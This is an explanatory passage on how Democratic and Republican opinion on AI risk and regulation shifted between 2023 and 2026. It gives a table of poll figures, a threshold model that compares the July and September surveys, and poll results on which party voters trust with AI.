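The figures from before September come from Daily Maverick (2023), YouGov, The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) and the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026). The later figures come from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026), Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial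 Intelligence* (2026) and *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters.

| Date | View | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI could threaten humanity | 60% (Biden voters) | 70% (Trump voters) | −10 |
| By March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | +9 |
| June 2026 | Worried that AI will cost someone in the household a job | 61% | 47% | +14 |
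| July 2026 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% | +1 |
| 15–16 September | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | +7 |
| 18–21 September | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | +22 |
| October 2026 | Want stricter regulation (Reuters/Ipsos) | 80% | 61% | +19 |
| October 2026 | Want more regulation (Navigator) | 74% | 61% | +13 |

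In 2023 Trump voters were the more worried group. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* later found the two parties level. Democrats seem to have become the more worried group before September 2026, since they were already more concerned that spring and early summer. The "hoax" posts came after this reversal, so they can't have caused it. Perhaps people worry more about a powerful technology when the other party holds the White House, as the Democrats did in 2023 and the Republicans did in 2026.

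The gap between Democrats and Republicans was one point in July and 24 points in September, but the September question had a higher threshold. Someone who finds AI "somewhat" risky counts in July and not in September. The effect of this difference can be estimated with a simple model that assumes worry follows a bell curve of the same width in each party. The September figures then put the average Democrat about 0.63 standard deviations above the average Republican. With 84% of Republicans over the lower threshold, the model predicts about 95% of Democrats, a gap of roughly 11 points rather than the one point found in July. The higher threshold therefore explains only part of the jump. The rest could be real division since July, or it could come from asking about "risk for society" in one survey and "very serious" risks in the other.

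Democrats and Republicans differ most over how serious the danger is and how fast AI is moving, the subjects on which Trump had taken a side. They differ much less over aims. Labow reports that similar shares of each party want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control.

Most Republicans also have not adopted Trump's view of regulation. Before his posts, Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) found that majorities in both parties supported government action, and a February and March survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that majorities in both said the government had done too little. Three weeks after the posts, 61% of Republicans still wanted stricter rules. According to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the Reuters/Ipsos poll, about a third of them thought the administration was not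 taking AI's risks seriously enough.

*Trump and AI* found that 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and another 42% were unsure. The survey took place one and two days after the "hoax" posts, so many respondents may not have seen them, and those who were unsure could still adopt Trump's view later.

When pollsters repeated a question, the public as a whole became slightly more worried. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI was harming society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, though a three-point change in a month may be noise. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, recorded a six-point rise in support for more regulation between December 2025 and October 2026. It also asked people to choose five priorities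 for the president and Congress. Despite the attacks, the share who included AI rose from 7% in December to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October.

Polls don't consistently favor either party on AI. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), voters preferred the Democrats on the issue by 51% to 46%, a difference within the margin of error. In mid-September, the *New York Times*/Siena poll gave Republicans a small lead, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a significant Democratic advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, which let people reject both parties, 39% trusted neither, 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Only about half of people who identify with a party thought their own side would handle AI better, Ortutay and Sanders reported for the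 Associated Press.
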